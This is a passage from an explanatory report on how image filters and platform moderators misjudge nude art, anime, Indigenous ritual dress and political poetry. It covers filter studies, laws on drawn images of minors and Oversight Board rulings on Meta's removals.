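Early filters counted the skin-coloured pixels in a picture and blocked it if they made up too large a share. Riccio and colleagues note that this could misclassify pictures of people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies. Cartoons would have been a problem too, because a beige wall in a cartoon can be exactly the same colour as a face.

Many later filters work in two steps. A neural network first turns the pixels into a list of numbers that summarise the shapes, textures and objects in the picture. A smaller component then multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total t into a score between 0 and 1:

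t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

As with text classifiers, the builders set the weights and the constant b by training on labelled examples. Together, the weights capture whatever happened to separate the sexual pictures from the rest in the training set, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "bare chest".

Other filters compare the picture with words. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion and has a list of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". The filter uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to turn pictures and descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar when the description fits the picture. If a picture's numbers are too close to those of a listed concept, the filter blocks it.

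Either type of filter could misjudge drawings. Skin in a photograph has pores, shadows and gradual changes of tone, whereas skin in anime is often a flat patch of colour inside an outline. A tight costume may be just as flat, so a clothed character can have nearly the same shape and texture as a naked one. A filter trained on photographs might mistake the clothed character for a naked one, or fail to recognise either as a body.

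The training pictures could also matter. If most of the anime in the training set was pornographic, large eyes and flat colours would predict the label "sexual" well, and harmless anime would get high scores. If most of the anime came from children's television, the filter might be too lenient.

### Nudes in museums and on Instagram

Riccio and colleagues tested three freely available filters because social media companies don't disclose theirs. They used 143 contemporary works that platforms had removed, 3,173 male and female nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

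| Filter | Censored contemporary art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble developed, wrongly flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive about nudity, not better at recognising art.

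They assume that artistic nudity should always be allowed, so they count every flag in the first two columns as a false positive. But some platforms forbid part of it, and a filter that blocks an image under such a rule is working as intended, even if the rule is bad. The figures therefore measure how often filters confuse artistic nudity with pornography, which may be more often than they misapply a company's policy.

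All three filters did worse on the contemporary works than on WikiArt, probably because of how the contemporary works were chosen rather than their age. The campaign group Don't Delete Art had collected them from artists whose pictures platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. Filters are likely to flag pictures that similar filters have already flagged, so the rates would presumably be lower for a random sample of contemporary nudes. Within WikiArt, newer works fared better. OpenNSFW2 flagged 50.8% of female nudes from before 1800 and 20.6% of those from 2000 onwards.

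Realism may be part of the explanation, since many of the contemporary works were photographic. The results for two painters weakly support this. All three filters flagged 11 of the 53 nudes by Zinaida Serebriakova, a Russian painter with a fairly naturalistic style, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, who stretched bodies and simplified faces. If departing from realism lowers a picture's score, anime might be flagged *less* often than realistic art. But the two painters also chose different poses and settings, and neither drew anything like anime.

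The sex of the people in a picture also matters. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of WikiArt's female nudes and 5.5% of its male ones, and Private Detector showed a similar gap. Filters could flag a style more often just because its artists mostly draw women.

Retraining the three filters on WikiArt nudes and pornography helped only with similar pictures. All three correctly classified more than 95% of new images of both kinds, but they still flagged about 40% of the censored contemporary art. Private Detector flagged 42.1% of those works, up from 21.5% before retraining. Adding harmless art to the training data is evidently not enough if it differs from the art being filtered, so a filter trained on oil paintings could still misjudge manga.

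Riccio and colleagues had more success using CLIP to compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity". This method passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. Part of the improvement was a trade-off, because the method also missed more of the pornography (17.2%).

### Painted nudity that filters miss

*UnsafeBench* compares real images from the web with AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues searched two large collections for potentially unsafe pictures and labelled about 10,000 of them as safe or unsafe, using 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy. The labellers agreed only moderately, so some of the "errors" in such tests are matters of opinion.

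The study scores each filter by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R), the share of unsafe pictures that the filter catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on generated ones. Two filters trained on real images also scored lower on generated ones, with NudeNet falling from 0.650 to 0.596 and NSFW_Detector from 0.783 to 0.678. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, scored higher on them, at 0.815 compared with 0.692 on real images. This pattern suggests that filters do best on the kind of picture they were trained on.

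A fall in F1 can mean more misses, more false alarms or both. Qu and colleagues examined the errors and found that the filters often passed AI-generated nudity in an artistic style as safe but rarely missed realistic nudity in real images. To test the effect of style, the researchers took real sexual and violent pictures that the filters had correctly flagged and used Stable Diffusion to make them look increasingly like oil paintings. They discarded any whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and their variations. The filters generally recognised the content less often as the style became stronger.

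This is evidence against the idea that filters flag everything drawn or painted as sexual, but the experiment could not have detected the error that anime artists complain about, which is flagging harmless art. Every original image was unsafe and every filter had already flagged it, so the only possible errors were failures to flag the altered versions. A filter that also flags harmless oil paintings would have gotten the same results.

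The two studies also define errors differently. Riccio and colleagues treat all artistic nudity as safe, whereas Qu and colleagues judge a picture by its content and intention, whatever its style. If a filter passed an explicit painted nude, that could be correct by the first standard but a miss by the second. Someone arguing that filters are too strict or too lenient with art could therefore cite whichever study supported their view.

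General-purpose models that can describe a picture in words can wrongly flag more safe pictures than older filters do. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that the company has long since replaced, was the best performer in *UnsafeBench*. In the category of hateful images, however, it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures, compared with 16.6% for an older type of filter called Q16.

### A detector with a category for anime

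One older detector had a category for Japanese-style drawings, but only for pornographic ones. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) used it in *DIFFUSIONDB* on 14 million pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion. The detector gave each picture a probability of belonging to each of five types: drawing, neutral, sexual, porn and hentai (pornographic anime and manga). They added up the last three probabilities and treated a total above 0.5 as unsafe.

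Adding the probabilities makes sense if the aim is to catch anything sexual, but it can go wrong when the detector is unsure. Suppose it gives a harmless anime portrait these probabilities:

| Drawing | Neutral | Hentai | Sexual | Porn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

"Drawing" is the most likely type by a clear margin, but the other three add up to 0.52, so the portrait counts as unsafe. These numbers are invented. Wang and colleagues do not report how the detector performed on anime or any other style.

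Overall, the detector's precision was 0.315, meaning that more than two thirds of its flags were wrong. Its recall was 0.972 in a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged pictures, but flagged pictures were much rarer in the whole collection. Correcting for this lowered the recall to 0.304, meaning that the detector also missed more than two thirds of the pictures it should have flagged.

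The paper does not give the false positive rate, but the correction allows a rough estimate. The correction multiplied the number of missed pictures by about 80, which implies that the detector flagged roughly 1 picture in 80. If 68.5% of those flags were wrong, the detector wrongly flagged a little under 1% of the harmless pictures on average, though the rate for a single style could be much higher.

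These measurements therefore don't fully support the complaints about anime. None of the three studies compares anime with other styles, and all the filters they tested date from 2024 or earlier. In a matched comparison, artists would draw the same non-sexual scenes of clearly adult characters as anime, as Western comics and in a realistic style, and researchers would then run current filters on every version.

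### When there is no picture to judge

Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent five commercial image generators 161 prompts on subjects that can carry a stigma, such as illness, poverty and nudity in art. The models or their platforms blocked 24.17% of the 805 attempts, most often by rejecting the prompt before drawing anything and less often by making the pictures and then withholding them.

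If a system rejects a prompt before making an image, the drawing style cannot have confused an image classifier, so the wording is the more likely cause. Among the audit's prompts about appearance, "a person with severe acne" and "an obese person" were blocked the most, though neither is sexual. Terms from Japanese comics could also confuse a text filter. For example, "boys' love" is the usual English name for a genre about romance between male characters, many of them adults, but a filter could treat "boys" as meaning children. The audit did not test this, and most of its prompts asked for "hyperrealistic" people.

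The audit also shows why blocks are hard to count. DALL-E 3, which the researchers used through a Microsoft website, sometimes showed a black screen, blurred the pictures or returned fewer than the usual four. An artist who asked for four pictures and got three might not realise that a filter had removed one. DALL-E 3 was the strictest of the five and Midjourney the most lenient, so an artist's experience could vary widely between services.

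### How old is a drawn character?

In anime, a character's age is often harder to judge than whether the image is sexual. Anime artists often give adults youthful faces, so viewers work out ages from height, build, clothes, jobs and the story. A filter given a single picture has only some of these clues, and one trained to estimate age from photographs may rely too much on the face.

Image services generally forbid sexual content involving minors, including drawn minors, and filters that block it are working correctly. Filters make mistakes when they block non-sexual scenes that include children, such as a family dinner or a school sports day, or allowed pictures of characters who are clearly adults. If a picture is sexual and the character's age is in real doubt, a block is defensible. A caption that gives the character's age as 25, or 900, doesn't remove the doubt if the character looks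 like a child.

Mistakes about age can produce misfires even if the sexual-content classifier treats drawings and photographs alike. Companies have good reason to apply a stricter threshold when a person appears to be a child. In an invented example, a service wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures at its normal threshold and 15% at the stricter one. Its age check mistakes 3% of photographed adults for children, but 30% of drawn ones. The false positive rates for harmless pictures of adults are then:

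Photographs: (0.97 × 2%) + (0.03 × 15%) ≈ 2.4%

Drawings: (0.70 × 2%) + (0.30 × 15%) = 5.9%

Adults in drawings would be wrongly blocked about two and a half times as often because of the age check alone. A better remedy than raising the stricter threshold would be to train the age check on drawings of adults and children in the same style. Raising the threshold would be a mistake because it would also let through more sexual pictures of children.

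### Drawn images in three legal systems

The law gives companies another reason for caution. The U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* covers visual depictions of any kind, including a "drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", even if the child doesn't exist. A sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal if it is obscene, and the most graphic images need only lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value to be illegal.

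American courts judge a work as a whole when deciding whether it is obscene. They ask whether it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex by community standards, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious value. An image filter usually analyzes one picture, so it cannot apply that test to a 300-page graphic novel.

In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) that prosecutors could not charge a man with possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in his own home. The court relied on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material, and on a 2002 ruling about images made without real children. Lee, who wrote the opinion, voiced some concern about the limits of what those rulings protect but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. The man still faces charges of producing such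 images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The images were photorealistic, not drawn, and the decision offers little help to an AI service, which makes and delivers images rather than keeping them at home.

State law can add to the federal rules. According to the Center for Online Safety and Liberty's *COSL files an anti-thoughtcrime amicus brief* (2025), Texas created a new felony in 2025 for possessing or promoting obscene images that appear to show a minor, including drawings and animation. The Center is a campaign group that opposes such laws.

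The United Kingdom is stricter about possession. The explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* describe an offence, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, of possessing a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic, show something on a list of sexual content, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. An image is pornographic if it must reasonably be assumed to have been made solely or mainly for sexual arousal. The offence applies even in a private home. The Act also covers imaginary children, and whether a character counts as a child depends on the impression the image gives, so one who looks like a child can count as one whatever age the story states.

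Photorealistic images come under a different British law. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, tells prosecutors to ask whether an image would look like a photograph if someone printed it. If so, they should treat it as a photograph when bringing charges, even if a computer made it.

When Japan's parliament made it a crime to possess child pornography in 2014, it left out purely fictional drawings. A much older part of the criminal code punishes distributing obscene material, including drawings. So a drawing that is legal to own in Tokyo may be illegal to own in London, and an American court might protect its owner but not the person who sent it.

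A global service has practical reasons to follow the strictest of these laws. It can't always tell where a user is, pictures cross borders, and one rule is easier to enforce than three. It could instead vary its rules by country, and companies don't always explain which approach they have chosen. Even the strictest law covers only sexual images, not a drawing of a school sports day, but a company afraid of breaking it may choose a filter threshold that sometimes blocks such a drawing.

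### The dispute over fictional images

People who want strict rules for fictional images often point to how fast AI can produce them. According to a North Dakota Legislature document, an American clearing house for reports of child exploitation received 1.5 million reports related to AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 67,000. The figure counts reports, not separate images or offenders, and does not single out drawings. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that in 2002 the Supreme Court could not have imagined such material at this scale and that its reasoning needs another look. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

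A fictional image can also contribute to harming a real child. Prosecutors in the Anderegg case say the defendant sent AI-generated images to a minor through Instagram. When images are photorealistic, investigators may also spend time looking for a victim who doesn't exist or dismiss a real one as computer-generated.

The Center for Online Safety and Liberty's campaign *Drawing the Line* (2025) argues that lawmakers increasingly treat invented scenes like records of real crimes, which puts artists at risk and does little for survivors. In *Drawing the line*, Malcolm (2025), who runs the campaign, wants to reserve the term "child sexual abuse material" for records of an actual crime against an identifiable victim. Malcolm writes that no evidence shows that fictional material encourages abuse. Malcolm also gives the example of a 17-year-old in Costa Rica whom police arrested over artwork on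 her blog.

Malcolm also argues that policing fiction takes resources away from real children. The campaign's figures for the United Kingdom show that prosecutions over real abuse images have fallen by nearly 60% since 2016–17, while those involving fictional content have risen by about a third, to roughly 40% of the total. The fall may be alarming, but these figures do not show that the fictional cases caused it. The larger fictional share is weak evidence, because much of the increase comes from the fall itself. For every 40 fictional and 60 real cases now, there were about 30 and 150 in 2016–17. Had the fictional cases stayed at 30, their share would still have doubled, from 17% to 33%.

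*What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal* (Keisha D, 2026), published by the same group, calls protecting children from real exploitation urgent but objects to rules based on a work's purpose. It argues that nobody can measure whether a story was "created primarily for sexual arousal", the test used in a ban by the story platform Wattpad. The objection concerns written fiction, but British law applies almost the same test to drawings. A classifier usually has only the image, so it can't consider evidence about why somebody made it, as a jury can.

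Neither side's argument requires a filter to block non-sexual scenes or allowed pictures of clearly adult characters. The two sides disagree about how bad it is to miss a sexual drawing of a fictional minor, and so about how many allowed images a filter may wrongly block to avoid missing one. The concern that sexual images of fictional minors could confuse investigators is strong for photorealistic images and weak for anime, which nobody would mistake for a photograph. The concern that an adult might send such an image to a child applies to both, and is a good reason for a company to keep the ban on drawn images even if it accepts that no real child was harmed in making them.

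## How have platforms treated ritual dress, Indigenous art and political poetry?

Platforms have wrongly removed or restricted posts showing ritual dress, Indigenous art and political poetry, and have usually admitted the mistake only after a protest or an outside review. Most of the well-documented cases come from the Oversight Board's rulings on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. These cases involve dances, an artwork, a cartoon and poems, so they are closer to creative work than survey questions are. But some of the posts are pictures of other people's customs, shared by tourists or newspapers.

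### Reed dances on YouTube

Each year, tens of thousands of unmarried girls and young women gather in Eswatini, formerly Swaziland, for the reed dance, which many of them perform bare-chested. Young Zulu women in South Africa hold reed dances too. In 2016, the video company TV Yabantu started a YouTube channel about African culture, which soon gained 3,000 to 4,000 subscribers a month. The Mail & Guardian's *‘Hey Google, our breasts aren’t sexual’* (2017) reports that YouTube began putting age limits on the channel's videos in April 2016 and restricted more than 50, while leaving similar ones unrestricted. YouTube also labelled the content unsuitable for most advertisers, and the channel lost viewers and income.

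Lazi Dlamini, who runs TV Yabantu, complained to Google, YouTube's owner. Dlamini said Google replied that the videos broke its standards and that anyone who disliked those standards didn't have to use the platform. In October 2017, about 100 people protested in Durban, including at least a dozen bare-breasted women with placards. Google then lifted the restrictions, saying it was not its policy to restrict nudity that was "culturally or traditionally appropriate". YouTube also apologised, according to the BBC's *YouTube lifts Swazi bare-breasted dancer restrictions*.

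If that was always the policy, the age limits were mistakes. But Dlamini could not have learned of the policy from the published rule quoted in the Mail & Guardian. That rule allowed nudity in videos whose main purpose was educational, documentary, scientific or artistic, and gave a documentary on breast cancer as its example. It would have more clearly allowed a foreign crew's documentary about the reed dance than a video by the dancers' own community.

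Neither news report identifies what first flagged the videos. The BBC notes that YouTube relied mostly on user reports at the time, so offended viewers may have flagged them rather than a classifier. Some of the dancers are minors, and a platform has good reason to be stricter about nudity involving children. The Google statements quoted in the two news reports don't mention the dancers' ages.

### A wampum belt

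In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a photograph of a wampum belt on Facebook. These belts are woven from shells, and their images record stories and agreements. This one was about Kamloops in British Columbia, where investigators had reported finding unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. The artist called the belt "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", which echoes an old slogan for forced assimilation. In the post, the artist explained each image, apologised for any pain it caused survivors and said its only purpose was to raise awareness.

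According to the Oversight Board, Meta's automated systems flagged the post as possible hate speech the next day, although no user had reported it. A human reviewer removed it the same day, and a second upheld the removal when the artist appealed. Meta called this an "enforcement error" only after the Board selected the case. It restored the post on 27 August but didn't tell the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board asked to see its messages to the artist.

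The software's role is defensible because "Kill the Indian" could be hate speech on its own, and the system passed the post to a person who could check. The two reviewers' mistakes are harder to excuse because the post itself included the explanation. Meta could not give specific reasons why both reviewers were wrong.

The Board asked Meta to study whether reviewers judge more accurately when they know that someone has contested the first decision. It also asked Meta to check how accurately reviewers apply the exceptions for art and for speech about human rights violations, and whether they do better with posts from their own region. The regional comparison would help show whether unfamiliarity causes errors. The Board later recorded that Meta had done this check, but gave no results.

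### One mistake, hundreds of removals

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground, and changed the crest's text to "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the post 16 months later because it matched a picture in one of the company's banks of banned images.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains how these banks work. When reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, they can add it to a bank, which stores a hash, a string of characters that software computes from the image. The software looks for the same image in new uploads and, for some banks, in older posts. A new post that matches can be removed without anyone reading it.

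A reviewer had added the police cartoon to the bank by mistake. Meta first justified the removal under its rule on dangerous individuals and organisations, then on appeal under its rule on violence and incitement, and finally admitted that the cartoon broke neither. The Oversight Board found that 215 people had appealed against the cartoon's removal and that 98% of them had won. Yet Meta left it in the bank until the case reached the Board.

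A bank concentrates errors, though it doesn't necessarily increase the average error rate. Suppose people post 1,000 copies of a harmless cartoon, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of misjudging it. If a different reviewer checks each copy and their errors are independent, Meta wrongly removes about 50 copies. If one reviewer decides for all of them through a bank, there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 copies stay up and a 5% chance that Meta removes them all. The average is 50 wrongful removals in both cases.

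Successful appeals should expose such a mistake quickly. If a correctly banned image had a 5% chance of winning each appeal, its chance of winning five in a row would be

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. Real appeals are less independent than this, because reviewers can make the same mistake about the same picture. Even so, a handful of wins would have been a good reason to check the bank, and Meta had about 211.

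Meta says some of its teams already had alarms for unusual numbers of appeals. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals. But it refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that the figures could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That can happen, but in this case the later step reversed individual removals without fixing what caused them.

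The 98% covers only people who appealed, all about the same picture, so it is not an error rate. By the earlier formula for clustered errors, with r = 1, the effective sample size is 215 / (1 + 214) = 1. The total number of removals is unclear, but if one affected user in 20 appealed, Meta would have removed about 4,300 copies.

Banks that several companies share could spread a mistake even further. Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes for terrorist content, according to a comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group (CDT, 2022). But the group thought the cartoon was probably in a bank belonging to Meta alone.

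### Two political poems

In September 2023, a Facebook user posted an image of a Korean poem, "The Scream of General Hong Beom-Do" by Lee Dong Soon. Hong led Korean forces against Japan in the early twentieth century, and the South Korean authorities wanted to move his bust out of the country's military academy because of his links with Soviet communists. In the poem, Lee imagines the general's feelings about the plan. He uses the word *wae-nom*, which Koreans once used for Japanese invaders and which has since become an insult for Japanese people.

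The Oversight Board's *Political Korean poem* reports that Meta removed a post containing the poem under a hate speech rule against cursing at people because of characteristics such as nationality. Meta had also removed the poet's own post, and users responded by sharing the poem more widely. After the Board raised the case, Meta decided that the word at issue described Japanese soldiers as invaders and restored the post. The account does not specify whether software or a person flagged it.

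*Wae-nom*, like the Ottoman word for "workshop" that now means "brothel", has a different meaning in its historical setting. But it is harder to judge, because it is hostile in both settings. A reviewer has to understand that the general is condemning an occupying army rather than all Japanese people. The Board had already dealt with a similar problem in its Russian Poem case, where Meta removed a post comparing the Russian army in Ukraine to Nazis.

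A system judged part of the second poem without considering the rest. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted the poem as a carousel, a series of eight images. It attacks President Javier Milei's government and people too indifferent to protest. The second image includes slurs for gay men and trans women in what may be a list of people affected by the government's policies.

According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta's software flagged the second image but missed the fourth, which repeats one of the slurs. The human moderator could see only the flagged image and removed it, leaving the other seven online. Meta also recorded a violation against the user, and a second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. Meta reversed the decision after the Board selected the case and the company's policy experts read the whole poem.

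Reviewers might have removed the post even if they had seen the whole carousel. Meta tells ordinary reviewers not to infer a writer's intent unless it is clear from the content itself. Its written exception for condemning slurs covers people who object to the slur or to hateful conduct, but the poem mostly condemns indifference. The Board concluded that either the restricted view or the restrictive guidance alone would have produced the wrong result. It told Meta to show moderators the full carousel, while accepting that this could slow them down.

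The removal also changed the work that remained. Readers may not know that anything is missing, as with the sentences Gemini left out of its translations.

### Four posts about Indigenous women

In June 2025, the Board ruled on four posts that showed bare-chested Indigenous women in non-sexual settings. Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* gives the details:

| Post | What flagged it | What Meta did | Board's ruling |
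|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of two Himba women, Instagram, July 2024 | A nudity classifier | Removed it, and upheld this on appeal | Restore |
| Video of a Himba dance, Instagram, July 2024 | The same classifier, twice | Removed it, and upheld this on appeal | Restore |
| Picture of Yanomami women, Instagram, March 2023 | A user, then a classifier for graphic violence | Removed it, then restored it as newsworthy | Leave up |
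| Picture of a Karo woman with an article about Maya parents, Facebook, May 2023 | A user | Left it up as an exception | Remove |

The Himba live in northern Namibia, and the person who posted the first picture was apparently a visitor. In the second post, a Himba man dances with bare-chested women in the background. The third came from a Brazilian political party, which praised government efforts against illegal mining on the land of the Yanomami, an Amazonian people. The fourth came from a German newspaper, with an article about an American journalist's visit to a Maya village in Mexico, but the woman pictured appears to be Karo, from Ethiopia.

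All four posts broke Meta's written rule, which bans photographs of women's nipples except in listed contexts, such as breastfeeding and protest. Because the rule itself caused the problem, training the classifier on more pictures of Himba women could not have solved it. If anything, a more accurate nudity classifier would remove more such pictures unless the rule changes.

Meta also knew about the culture. Its confidential guidelines let specialists approve Indigenous nudity under a "spirit of the policy" allowance, which applies when a strict reading of a rule would defeat its purpose. Meta could also leave up newsworthy posts that broke its rules. Whether the Himba removals were misfires therefore depends on whether exceptions that users can't read count as part of a company's policy.

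### Custom and implied consent

Meta said it was cautious because it restricts nudity partly to stop people from sharing intimate pictures without consent, and it saw no sign that the Himba women had agreed to appear on Instagram. It also thought there was a greater risk that people would sexualise these posts. It found no sign of likely consent in the Yanomami picture either, but decided the political message outweighed the risk. It assumed the woman in the Karo picture had probably consented, because a newspaper had published it.

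The Oversight Board found that Meta had not followed its own guidelines, which focus on custom. Under the Board's reading, Meta should first ask whether bare-chested nudity is an accepted part of the people's customs and beliefs. If it is, and the post reflects those customs, Meta should treat this as implied consent, particularly when members of the group share the picture themselves. The Board added that the post must not misrepresent the custom, for example by sexualising it or using it as clickbait.

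Both Himba posts passed this test. The women in the first picture look straight at the camera from close up, and other pictures in the post show them with the visitor. Meta's reviewers could see only one picture, a limitation that later affected the Argentine poem too. The dance appears to have been filmed from close by at a public performance, so the dancers probably knew about the camera.

These are signs of awareness more than of consent. A woman who poses with a tourist may not expect strangers around the world to see the picture, and the Board concedes that agreeing to be photographed does not always mean agreeing to the picture's distribution. A group's customs can't establish an individual's consent either, since members may disagree. But if Meta required proof of consent for every picture, few pictures of public ceremonies could stay up.

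The Karo picture divided the Board. The majority wanted Meta to remove it because the article never mentioned the Karo and was about the Maya, who have no comparable tradition of nudity. They thought the newspaper probably knew the woman was not Maya, and that using her picture misrepresented her culture and harmed her privacy and dignity.

A minority thought Meta was right to leave the post up. They argued that nudity was normal in the woman's culture, that the Karo had often let people photograph them, and that nothing suggested she objected. They considered the mix-up a small mistake by somebody else, because the newspaper had relied on a photo agency in good faith. They also argued that the picture could not have invaded a Maya person's privacy, since it did not show a Maya person.

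The picture was misleading, as the majority says, but a picture of a fully clothed Karo woman would have misrepresented the Karo and the Maya just as much, and the nudity rule would not have applied to it. The majority's best reply is that nudity makes the misuse worse, because the newspaper may have used the woman's body to attract clicks. That depends on the newspaper's motive, and neither side had direct evidence of it.

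### An exception that few people can use

The Board recommended that Meta include its exception for Indigenous nudity in the public rule, but apply it only to cases escalated to specialists. It reasoned that ordinary reviewers lack the context to judge custom and misrepresentation.

The four cases show the weakness of relying on escalation. Meta removed both Himba posts without the specialists considering them first. The two posts that stayed up came from accounts in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives some users extra review. Even the programme did not protect the Brazilian party at first. The party got its picture back by writing to a personal contact at Meta, which a Himba teenager is unlikely to have. Meta acknowledged to the Board that deciding exceptions this way can lead to unequal treatment.

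A public exception would let people know what to ask for, but it would help ordinary users only if their cases reached the specialists. The Board therefore suggested that routine reviewers look for clues such as hashtags, body paint and jewellery, and pass on posts that might qualify. Meta replied that new nudity exceptions are hard to enforce with its current technology. The Board pointed out that Meta already has to distinguish protest from other nudity.

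Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its recommendations. In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), Meta promised to restore the Himba posts and remove the Karo picture within seven days of the ruling. On 1 August 2025, it said only that it was "assessing feasibility" of the public exception. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) introduced Meta's next progress report in March 2026. In that progress report's appendix, Meta gave the same status and said work was continuing. Meta also had not finished its promised public explanation of the "spirit of the policy" allowance.

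As of late November 2026, Meta's public rule on *Adult nudity and sexual activity* still has no exception for Indigenous custom, so a Himba woman can break it by posting an ordinary picture of herself in traditional dress. The Board noted that the rule also covers content showing bare-chested women at the reed dance, which YouTube decided to allow in 2017.

The rule also treats artists differently depending on their medium. Meta allows nudity in "real-world art" such as paintings and sculptures, sometimes with a warning label or an age limit, but treats digital images much like photographs. An artist could post a painting of a bare-chested Himba woman but not the same picture drawn on a tablet. This distinction may help Meta control AI-generated pornography, but it does not depend on whether the picture is sexual.

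### Slurs in songs and history

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed under its hate speech rules and restored after the Board intervened. Two clearly concern cultural expression. One is a video of an American rap battle in which a white rapper answers a Black rapper's lyrics by replacing a racial slur with one for white people. The other is a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century rebel against British rule. "Chamar" is a caste name long used as an insult against Dalits, and many Dalits now use it with pride. The video could hardly tell his story without the word, because it is part of his name.

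The other three were a Greek podcast clip with two drag queens, a Turkish speaker's video about being gay in Berlin, and an affectionate comment to a friend in Ecuador. In *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta accepts that all five removals were errors. Two months earlier, Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) covered a Brazilian carousel about the love stories of older generations of women, which Meta had removed over a reclaimed slur.

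Like the *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters that Anthropic's classifiers flagged, the rap battle shows that errors also occur with familiar American culture.

The Oversight Board notes that only one of the five posts was in English and suggests that Meta removes too much speech from vulnerable groups, especially in languages other than English. That may be true, but five selected cases aren't enough to establish it. Most of Meta's users live outside English-speaking countries, so the same mix of languages could easily occur even if error rates were equal in every language.

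Even a longer list of such decisions would not give an error rate. The slur cases and the Korean poem are summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so all of them involve errors by definition. For full decisions, the Board picks cases that raise important or difficult questions. Neither method counts the harmless posts that Meta left alone, and none of these cases includes a comparable Western work that Meta treated better.

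Meta could provide better evidence. In 2024, the Board asked it to publish its internal accuracy checks on hate speech in a form that allows comparisons between languages or regions. Meta says it has launched the first version of a new measurement system, but by June 2026 it had not shared the data. The data would help show whether Meta misjudges posts in Hindi more often than posts in English. It could show the same for poems and ordinary arguments only if Meta also separated creative work from other posts.

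## When does cultural knowledge reveal harm, and who speaks for a culture?

In May 2025, a Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the American comedy *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labeled the characters "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a monkey emoji. The joke likened Black players to a monkey that two Spanish clubs wanted. The video was still up after more than 22,000 views and 12 complaints.

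Most of the errors in earlier sections were wrongful blocks, but a reviewer who doesn't understand a post can also leave abuse online. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, a decision from February 2026, covers a comment from Ireland and a video. The comment replied to a separate Instagram video that condemned racism, and used monkey emojis to mean Black people. Meta's classifiers identified both posts but took no action, and human reviewers left them up when users appealed. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the Board had chosen the cases.

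Cultural ignorance probably explains only part of this. Racists in many countries compare Black people to monkeys, so a reviewer needed little local knowledge to understand the Irish comment. The Brazilian video was harder to understand because the film clip, the clubs' names and the emoji are each harmless alone. Someone who follows Brazilian football would connect them faster.

The Board wants Meta to send posts to reviewers who know the language and the region. Meta told the Board that it now uses language models to double-check some decisions, mainly about posts flagged for removal. That may prevent wrongful removals, but it wouldn't catch posts like these two, which the first system never flagged.

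### Insults that outsiders miss

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness on a larger scale. It contains 10,709 written requests for pictures of everyday scenes that most people would find unremarkable, but each scene has a harmful meaning in one of six regions. For example, a hand gesture that means "good" in one country can be obscene in another. Another 2,648 requests, with harm that anyone could recognise, served as controls.

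The judge for each region was a language model told to act as a cultural anthropologist and given notes on local history and customs. The culture-blind judge was the same model without the persona or the notes. On a scale from 0 to 10, each judge rated how strongly a scene expressed a particular type of harm.

The regional judges gave the culture-specific scenes an average score of 7.74, while the culture-blind judge gave them 6.92, a gap of 0.82 points. On the controls, the gap was only 0.02. The culture-blind judge therefore underrated harm that takes local knowledge to recognise, but was not more lenient in general.

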